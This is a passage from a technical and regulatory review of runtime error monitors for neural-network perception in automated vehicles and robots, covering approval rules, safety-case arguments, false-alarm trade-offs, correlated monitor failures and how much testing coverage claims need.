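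But the same proposal lists three kinds of problem: warning signals from other vehicle systems, faults that a driver would notice without a warning signal, and faults within the driving system itself. A network that misses someone in glare fits only the third kind, and only if weak training counts as a fault. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a guide from Foretellix, which sells testing software, gives a sensor or computer failure as its examples of a "failure situation". According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, another guidance proposal, on which system failures manufacturers must report, lists hardware failures, lost redundancy and degraded computing capability. The narrow reading therefore looks more likely. The drafters intend the guidance to explain the rules without adding obligations, so it can't settle the matter by creating a new one.

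Countries may still agree on an interpretation. GlobalAutoRegs' *GRVA Workshop on ADS Implementation Kick-off Meeting* lists a first session on the practical application of the new rules for 15 October.

### Low sun inside or outside the permitted conditions

Manufacturers have to describe the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is intended to drive, including weather and lighting. The ODD they choose affects what kind of monitor the car needs.

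If the manufacturer excludes low sun from the car's operating conditions, the car has to recognise low sun and stop driving itself. It could do so without a learned monitor, by calculating the sun's position from the time, the car's location and its heading. Also checking the camera image for saturated pixels would avoid ending automated driving when thick cloud hides the sun. Neither check needs to detect a pedestrian that the object detector missed.

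If the manufacturer includes low sun in the operational design domain (ODD), the car has to drive safely in it, and checking that the car is inside the ODD gives no warning when the camera misses a pedestrian. An error monitor might, but the manufacturer could also argue that the lidar finds pedestrians when the camera can't. According to Foretellix, the safety case has to show that the tests reasonably cover the ODD and its boundaries, including scenarios in which the system must start a fallback. A manufacturer could meet this requirement for testing before approval without an error monitor.

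The rules also compare the system with a "competent and careful human driver". GlobalAutoRegs summarises a guidance proposal that treats this as a general concept and lets manufacturers choose how to apply it. A careful driver slows down when dazzled, so a car that keeps its speed when glare impairs its detector, and has no other sensor to rely on, would seem to fall short. The comparison therefore gives manufacturers an indirect reason to detect degraded perception.

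After release, manufacturers have to monitor their fleets and report safety-relevant events. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one proposal would require them to report systematic or repeated departures from the driving requirements. If a model regularly missed pedestrians in low sun, the manufacturer would have to report it. But the car is unlikely to record a miss that causes no harm as an event unless a monitor, another sensor or a later check of the data reveals it.

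None of this applies to driver-assistance systems, which have a separate UN regulation. In that regulation, the UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, acknowledges that these systems may not recognise certain environmental conditions. It expects the driver to be in control at all times, which makes the driver the final check on the system's perception.

### National and European law

The EU already has its own approval rules, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The European Commission limits them to fully automated vehicles operating in a predefined area or on a fixed route between two points, and to automated valet parking. Under an undated Commission document, an automated system "shall recognize" whether it is within its operating domain, and must operate only there. The document also requires perception good enough for any situation within that domain. Neither requirement obliges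 the system to recognise individual detector errors.

The European Commission (2025) explains in a legislative proposal that UN regulations can enter EU law as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules. Regulation 185 may therefore eventually affect European approvals as well.

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a system for authorising self-driving vehicles. Its safety principles must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. The Act itself contains no duty to detect perception errors. It leaves technical detail to later regulations, and the government has planned full implementation for the second half of 2027.

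As of March 2026, the US had no federal regulation specific to automated driving systems, according to Sidley. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be specific and objective. A safety-case rule without numerical limits fits poorly into that system. The US voted for the UN rules under the 1998 agreement, but the vote doesn't change US law. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a request for comment by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting the rules and to give written notice if it can't. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes federal agencies as pursuing regulatory relief for manufacturers in the first half of 2026, which makes a new federal duty to monitor perception less likely in the near term.

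California's Vehicle Code requires an automated vehicle with an operator to alert that person if it detects a failure of the autonomous technology. The vehicle must also be able to stop if the operator doesn't take control. The duty to alert begins only once the vehicle has detected a failure, so the law doesn't require the vehicle to recognize every time it misses a pedestrian.

### The AI Act and type-approved cars

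Papers often cite the EU AI Act as a reason to build monitors. The Act requires risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It mentions backup or fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness, but doesn't require a separate monitor that estimates when the system is wrong.

Most of these duties don't apply directly to cars. The Act lists the EU's vehicle type-approval law in Section B of Annex I, and Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in products covered by Section B laws from nearly all of the Act. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components. Carmakers would then have to comply with those rules, which might not mention monitoring.

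Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties still don't apply directly to type-approved cars, so a paper that cites the Act as a legal requirement for monitors in such cars overstates its reach, although the Act may influence future vehicle rules.

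### Robots that stop for anything

Robot standards avoid much of the problem by relying on sensors that don't have to recognise people. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks in factories and warehouses. A typical truck carries a safety-rated laser scanner, which sweeps a beam across a horizontal plane near the floor and stops the truck if anything enters a zone ahead, without classifying the object. The scanner also checks itself for faults such as a dirty window.

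ISO 3691-4 specifies test objects for detecting people, including a cylinder 20 centimetres across lying in the truck's path and an upright one 7 centimetres across, about as thick as a leg. It also requires performance level d, which means a probability of dangerous failure below one in a million per hour. This figure concerns failures of the safety equipment and assumes that a working scanner detects the objects it was built to detect, which nobody can assume of a neural network.

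The approach works because the robots are slow. A truck moving at 1.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and gentle braking at 1 m/s², stops in about 1.6 metres, well within a scanner's range. A car at 50 km/h needs about 23 metres even with firm braking, and it couldn't drive past a parked car if it stopped for every object within that distance.

Manufacturers can therefore use a learned detector to plan smoother routes or slow down early for people, while the scanner provides the safety function. If the detector misses someone standing in the scanned plane, the truck still stops. A monitor on the detector might reduce abrupt stops, but that person's safety doesn't depend on it.

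The scanner can't detect a tabletop or a raised load above its plane. If a manufacturer relied on a learned detector to prevent those collisions, the detector would become part of the safety function and the manufacturer would need evidence of its reliability. Adding a monitor that catches half of the detector's misses only halves the rate of misses that go uncaught. If the detector missed one dangerous obstacle every thousand hours, the monitor would have to catch 99.9% of the misses, in time to stop, to reduce the rate to one every million hours.

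The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires independent assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is less clear whether this covers a detector whose weights stay fixed after training, as they do in most of the detectors and monitors in published tests.

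## The safety argument for introspection, premise by premise

To rely on a monitor for safety, a manufacturer has to show more than that it can recognise errors. The full argument has six premises:

1. The detector will make dangerous errors.
2. The monitor catches enough of them.
3. It catches them in time.
4. The fallback is safer than continuing.
5. The harm from false alarms doesn't cancel the gain.
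6. All of this holds on the road as well as in tests.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives a shorter version of the argument, in which the monitor has to detect that the vehicle may be about to leave its permitted range of behaviour and then bring it back. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses three probabilities: that the monitor detects a failure, that the system then intervenes in time, and that a timely intervention contains the harm. Each is conditional on the one before, so they multiply. If the monitor detects 95% of dangerous errors, the system intervenes in time for 80% of those, and 90% of the timely interventions work, the system contains about 68% of dangerous errors.

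### The detector will make dangerous errors

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) explains why some errors will remain however much data engineers collect. Rare situations are hard to cover, and roads keep changing. When electric scooters appeared, for example, many datasets contained none, so a detector would generally classify the riders as pedestrians. A rider at 20 km/h covers 11 metres in two seconds, while someone on foot covers about 3, so a planner that uses walking speed could be badly wrong about where the rider will be.

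Some errors of this kind aren't dangerous. Abrecht and colleagues point out that if a detector mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops. Dangerous errors might therefore become so rare that a monitor isn't worth having.

A manufacturer would find it hard to prove that dangerous errors are so rare. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider random testing feasible for failure probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000 per demand, meaning each time the system has to act. A taxi in a busy city may pass 10,000 pedestrians within weeks. This makes the first premise the safest of the six, although it leaves open whether dangerous errors are common enough to justify the false alarms.

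### The monitor catches enough of them, in time

Many monitors perform better than chance, but most tests score them on all errors rather than on dangerous ones. Suppose a detector misses 95 parked cars that don't matter and five people in the vehicle's lane. A monitor that flags 90 of the missed cars and none of the missed people has 90% recall over all errors but covers none of the dangerous ones. A learned monitor could come close to this because it learns mostly from the most common errors.

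One reply is that a dangerous error usually lasts for several frames, so the monitor has several chances to catch it. If it flags the error in 30% of frames, independently each time, it has a 97% chance of raising at least one alarm within ten frames. But if it can't recognise this kind of miss, extra frames don't help. Only tests on dangerous errors can show which case applies, and such tests are small. Salvi and colleagues' test, for example, had only about a dozen hazardous misses.

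Timing makes the requirement stricter, because an alarm that comes too late adds nothing to coverage. Engineers can gain time by making the vehicle drive more slowly where its view is poor. The lower speed also reduces the harm from errors the monitor misses, so some of the benefit would come from driving slowly rather than the monitor.

### The fallback is safer than continuing

If stopping is more dangerous than driving on, a monitor that catches more errors does more harm. In the drone-landing test by Guérin and colleagues, the safety gain was sometimes negative because the monitor rejected good landing areas.

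The right fallback also depends on the error. If the detector reports a car that isn't there, the vehicle brakes for no reason. A monitor may recognise the error, but if its fallback is also to brake, the vehicle still brakes unnecessarily. Ignoring the reported car would prevent this, but it is very dangerous if the monitor is wrong and the car is real.

Engineers can choose the fallback to suit the situation, but some of the safest fallbacks need working perception. Pulling over onto the hard shoulder is safe only if the shoulder is empty, and the detector that would normally check this may be the one that has just failed.

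### False alarms do not cancel the gain

Suppose the detector makes e dangerous errors per hour. The chance that an error causes harm is r if the monitor doesn't catch it and u if it does. The monitor has coverage c and raises a false alarms per hour, each with a chance v of causing harm. The expected harm per hour is then

without the monitor: e × r

with the monitor: e × (1 − c) × r + e × c × u + a × v

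The monitor makes the vehicle safer only if the second amount is smaller, which simplifies to

e × c × (r − u) > a × v

The left side is the harm that correct alarms prevent, and the right side is the harm that false alarms cause. The table gives the expected number of harmful events in a million hours of driving, using the invented values e = 0.01, r = 0.1, c = 0.9, u = 0.01 and v = 0.001.

| Monitor | From detector errors | From false alarms | Total |
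|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| One false alarm per hour | 190 | 1,000 | 1,190 |
| One false alarm per ten hours | 190 | 100 | 290 |

A monitor that catches 90% of dangerous errors makes this vehicle less safe if it raises one false alarm per hour. If it raises one every ten hours, it prevents 71% of the harm. The break-even point is 0.81 false alarms per hour, or one every 74 minutes.

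At ten frames a second, one false alarm in ten hours is one in 360,000 frames. The *TRIM* monitor flagged 23.9% of error-free frames even at 50% recall, so it couldn't trigger emergency stops on its own. A milder response allows far more false alarms. If slowing down gently causes harm once in a million times, the vehicle in the example could tolerate 810 false alarms per hour. At that rate, it would slow down about every four seconds, which is almost the same as driving slowly all the time.

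Improving the detector can turn a useful monitor into a harmful one. If dangerous errors become ten times rarer and nothing else changes, the vehicle has 100 harmful events per million hours without the monitor. With the monitor raising one false alarm every ten hours, it has 119, of which 19 come from detector errors and 100 from false alarms.

The condition treats all harm as equally bad. Littlewood and Rushby use a similar formula that gives separate weights to the harm from missed failures and the harm from false alarms. A single value for v can also be misleading, because a false alarm may come when the fallback is most dangerous. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. An onboard monitor was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of a faulty data connection, but the aircraft really was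 rolling that fast. The alarm reset the connection, which blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but its designers had not allowed for a real roll at that rate.

### The results hold on the road

Every value in the condition comes from tests or estimates, and Guérin and colleagues warn that results for one model and set of conditions may not apply to another. Manufacturers also keep retraining their networks. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) used the CARLA simulator to test the assumption that coverage stays the same when a network improves, so that the vehicle must become safer.

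A neural network drove their car directly from sensor data, without a separate object detector. The monitor was an ordinary program that tracked obstacles with lidar and braked if the car got too close. The researchers saved five versions of the network at different stages of training and tested each in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations. They first let each version drive without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed each drive with the monitor, which could brake only in the last two seconds before a crash.

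Coverage here is the share of crashes that the monitor prevented. The table shows the results with twice the usual number of vehicles, converted to crashes per 100 km.

| Version of the network | Crashes without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 71% | 27.8 |
| 2 | 69 | 75% | 17.3 |
| 3 | 76 | 71% | 22.0 |
| 4 | 79 | 73% | 21.3 |
| 5 | 51 | 60% | 20.4 |

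Version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 without the monitor, but 18% more often with it. This reversal occurred at all four traffic levels, though the increase was only 4% in the lightest traffic. An engineer who combined version 5's crash rate without the monitor with the coverage measured for version 2 would have underestimated the vehicle's crash rate by an average of 39% across the four levels.

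Training that only removed mistakes would have lowered coverage without making the vehicle less safe. Suppose a network causes 80 crashes that the monitor can prevent and 20 that it can't. If training removes 70 of the preventable ones, coverage falls from 80% to 33%, but the monitored vehicle still crashes 20 times. In the simulation, crashes that the monitor couldn't prevent rose from 17.3 to 20.4 per 100 km, so the later version must also have made new mistakes.

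The size of the effect means little for real cars, because all five versions came from one immature network that crashed at least once every four kilometres or so on its own. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does. The monitor also checked the car's driving rather than a detector's bounding boxes, but an updated detector could shift its errors in the same way.

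The test favoured the monitor by letting it prevent crashes but never cause one. In heavy traffic with version 5, the monitor raised false alerts in 0.8% of the time steps in which the car was safe. At ten steps a second, that is nearly 290 steps an hour. On a real road, braking hard in response to false alerts could cause rear-end collisions.

### When two monitors miss the same errors

How much a second monitor raises coverage depends on how often it misses the same errors as the first. If each monitor misses 10% of dangerous errors, the two together miss 10% when they miss exactly the same errors, 1% when their misses are independent, and none when their misses never overlap.

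Littlewood and Rushby report that experiments with separately developed software show that different versions can't be assumed to fail independently. Their explanation is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too. For two monitors, this gives

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses) + covariance of difficulty

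The covariance measures how far the errors that are hard for one monitor are also hard for the other. Suppose 90% of dangerous errors are easy and each monitor misses 2% of them. The other 10% are hard, perhaps people in dark clothes at night, and each monitor misses 82% of those. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, together they miss

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8%

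That is nearly seven times the 1% expected if the monitors' misses were independent. A test that mixes all conditions would not reveal the cause, because each monitor's overall miss rate is the same in both cases.

Hard scenes can also make the detector and the monitor fail together. Most of a detector's real errors come from such scenes, where the monitor is probably weaker too. Testing the monitor by deleting correct boxes from easy images will therefore overstate its coverage. In the extreme case of deliberate attacks, Ferreira and colleagues warn that inputs designed to fool a network, such as black lines painted on a road to imitate lane markings, are likely to fool general-purpose monitors as well.

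Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend using different kinds of components and safety monitors, but advise engineers not to assume that these fail independently and to base estimates of correlation on experiments where possible. One such experiment is to run two monitors on the same dangerous errors and count how many both miss. If each misses 30 out of 300, both would miss about three if their failures were independent. Twenty joint misses would indicate a large shared blind spot.

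Different sources of evidence can make the overlap smaller. For example, Ramanagopal and colleagues' comparisons over time mostly found different missed cars from their comparisons between stereo images. Two learned monitors that use the same activations and training labels are much less likely to differ.

### A checker that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid the covariance when one of two systems is very simple. Their example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power plant where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it has no faults. The plant's assessors instead required it to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

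For the simple system, they ask how likely it is to contain any fault that could make it fail, rather than how often it fails. They then make a deliberately pessimistic assumption: if it has such a fault, it fails every time the complex system does. This gives

P(both fail) ≤ P(complex system fails) × P(simple system is imperfect)

If the complex system fails on one demand in 1,000 and the simple one has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. Multiplying is valid here, even though a hard demand can make two fallible systems fail together, because whether the simple system has a fault doesn't depend on the demand.

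Assessors may still have doubts that apply to both systems, such as whether both teams misunderstood a safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby suggest adding a cautious allowance for such doubts, such as 1 in 100,000, which here doubles the limit to 1 in 50,000. They extend the argument to monitors, with an allowance for anything the monitor shares with the system it checks, such as a sensor.

This argument gives no credit for a learned monitor. Engineers know that the monitor misses some errors, so its probability of being imperfect is 1, and the limit is the detector's own failure rate. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, considers a "quasi-perfect" system instead of a perfect one, but a monitor that misses one dangerous error in ten is also far from quasi-perfect.

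More training wouldn't remove the problem. Littlewood and Rushby explain that perfection is the wrong standard for a condition that a system has to infer from its sensors, because the inference works better on some occasions than on others. This clearly applies to a monitor that infers a missed pedestrian from activations, so its reliability again depends on how difficult the scene is.

Parts of a monitor may still qualify. Engineers could prove that a short program correctly compares two lists of objects or checks a rule in temporal logic. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* takes a similar approach in its example, where the sensor uses machine learning but the guards that check the vehicle's state don't, because learned guards might be impossible to verify. The proof covers only the comparison, though, so if both lists omit a pedestrian, a correct program will still report that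 they agree.

### What each family of monitors can catch

No single monitor is close to perfect, so a manufacturer would have to combine several with different weaknesses. The table shows what each family of monitors contributes.

| Family | Errors it can catch | Blind spots | Premise it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates | Wrong classes, misplaced boxes and doubtful low-scoring boxes | Objects with no box, and confident mistakes | Catches enough errors |
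| Conformal margins | Boxes that don't cover the whole object | Most objects with no box, and changed conditions | Fallback is safer, because the planner can leave more room |
| Novelty alarms | Errors caused by unfamiliar objects or conditions | Errors in familiar scenes | Holds on the road, by flagging conditions outside the tests |
| Learned failure predictors | Missed objects similar to earlier misses | New kinds of failure, and updated detectors | Catches enough errors |
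| Checks over time | Lost tracks, flickering boxes and changes of class | Objects the detector never finds | Catches enough errors |
| Checks between sensors | Objects that only one sensor detects | Mistakes that the sensors share | Catches errors in time, because no earlier detection is needed |
| Records of past performance | Errors that recur in a place or under similar conditions | New places, changed roads and updated detectors | Catches errors in time, before the vehicle arrives |

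If no sensor ever detects a pedestrian in a familiar scene on a new street, only a learned failure predictor has much chance of catching the miss, and only if the activations contain some trace of the pedestrian. No family of methods directly supports the premise about false alarms, since each new monitor adds false alarms of its own.

### Combining the alarms

The simplest rules for combining two monitors are to respond when either raises an alarm, or only when both do. The table applies the net-gain condition to two monitors that each have 90% coverage and one false alarm per ten hours. It uses the earlier values and assumes that false alarms never coincide. The last column uses the example with easy and hard errors.

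| Respond to | Harm prevented per million hours, independent misses | Harm prevented per million hours, shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 710 | 710 |
| Either of the two | 691 | 639 |
| Both together | 729 | 781 |

If the vehicle responds to either monitor's alarm, coverage rises to 99% when their misses are independent. But the vehicle is slightly less safe than with one monitor, because the extra false alarms outweigh the gain. The second monitor is worth adding only if it raises at most one false alarm every 12 hours when misses are independent, or one every 34 hours when the same cases are difficult for both monitors.

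Requiring both alarms works best here, even though coverage falls to 81% if the misses are independent. Shared difficulty helps this rule because monitors that miss the same errors also catch the same ones. But false alarms can also share causes, such as a crowded street. If all the false alarms coincided, the gain with shared difficulty would drop from 781 to 681, which is less than the gain from one monitor alone.

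The best rule for combining two monitors depends on how the vehicle responds to an alarm. If a false alarm is ten times less harmful because the vehicle only slows down, responding to either monitor's alarm prevents 871 harmful events when the monitors miss errors independently, compared with 800 for one monitor and 729 for requiring both alarms. A vehicle could therefore slow down after one alarm and stop only after two.

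It also matters whether the error behind an alarm affects driving. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) recommends monitoring both individual components and the whole system, and combining the information. The system can then ignore an error that doesn't affect its driving decision, such as a harmless misclassification. If the error does matter, the system can switch to a simpler controller, and engineers can use the recorded case to improve the design. Ignoring harmless errors would prevent many needless responses, but the system has to judge correctly that they are harmless, and it can't judge this for an object whose position it doesn't know.

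### How much testing a coverage claim needs

Suppose a monitor catches all n dangerous errors in a test. Engineers can claim a coverage of at least c with 95% confidence if

cⁿ ≤ 0.05

because a monitor with lower coverage would then have had less than a 5% chance of such a result. The table shows how many errors this takes, and how much driving is needed to collect them if the detector makes one dangerous error per 100 hours.

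| Coverage claimed | Errors needed if the monitor catches all | Errors needed if it misses one | Driving time if it catches all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 2,900 hours |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 29,900 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 299,500 hours |

These have to be separate errors, not the same error in successive frames. Engineers also have to find the errors that triggered no alarm, which requires annotations or an independent sensor. If they review only the alarms, every error they find is one the monitor caught, and coverage appears to be 100%.

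Showing that the false alarm rate is low takes much less driving. Thirty hours without a false alarm are enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one per ten hours. The probability that a false alarm causes harm is harder to measure. Engineers would need about 3,000 harmless false alarms to show that it is below 1 in 1,000, and at one false alarm per ten hours, that would take about 30,000 hours of driving.

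Testing the detector and monitor separately seems to require much less driving. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that fewer than one dangerous error per million hours goes uncaught. Testing the whole vehicle would take about 3 million hours without an uncaught dangerous error. With separate tests, the manufacturer could show in about 3,000 hours that the detector makes fewer than one dangerous error per 1,000 hours, and use 2,995 simulated errors to show that the monitor catches 99.9% of dangerous errors. Multiplying the detector's error rate by the monitor's 0.1% miss rate gives the target.

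Terrosi and colleagues call this solution illusory, because coverage depends on the mix of errors the monitored system makes. The simulated errors must match those of the current network in the current conditions, which is hard to check when 3,000 hours of driving contain few or no dangerous errors for comparison. Bloomfield and colleagues add that engineers need to establish confidence in the simulator.

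### Retesting after each detector update

A new version of the detector can make different errors, so Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to reassess the network and monitor together after every change to the network. A coverage of 99% measured on the old detector is not evidence of the same coverage on the new one, even if the monitor is unchanged.

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, make replacing the monitor part of the update process. In their example, the monitored network classifies German traffic signs. They add haze and blur to ordinary images at various strengths. With two effects at five strengths each, this gives 25 degraded copies of the dataset. They measure the classifier's accuracy on each copy and give all its images one label:

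| Accuracy on the degraded dataset | Vehicle's response |
|---|---|
| Above 70% | Drive normally |
| 40% to 70% | Limit the top speed |
| Below 40% | Stop or hand over to a person |

A second network, the monitor, learns to predict the label from the image. When engineers retrain the classifier, they can repeat these steps without annotating any images, because a degraded image shows the same sign as the original and can keep its annotation. They do need to run a new coverage test for the new monitor. Every image in a copy has the same label, whether or not the classifier identified the sign in that image correctly, so the monitor learns to recognise poor conditions rather than individual errors.

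Engineers may weaken a monitor by using its alarms to improve the detector. Suppose a monitor catches 90 of 100 dangerous errors, and retraining the detector on recordings from those alarms removes 80 of the 90. The retrained detector makes 20 dangerous errors and the monitor catches 10 of them, so its coverage falls from 90% to 50%. The vehicle is safer, because 80 errors no longer occur and the same 10 go uncaught. But the monitor now prevents only a ninth as much harm, and if it still raises as many false alarms, it may no longer meet the net-gain condition.

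Testing can also limit how often a manufacturer releases updates. At one dangerous error per 100 hours, a fleet of 1,000 cars each driving an hour a day takes about a month to collect the 299 errors needed to claim 99% coverage. Running the new detector and monitor on stored recordings would be much faster, provided the manufacturer has kept complete drives. If it has kept only the moments when the old monitor raised an alarm, the deleted footage may contain the new detector's errors.
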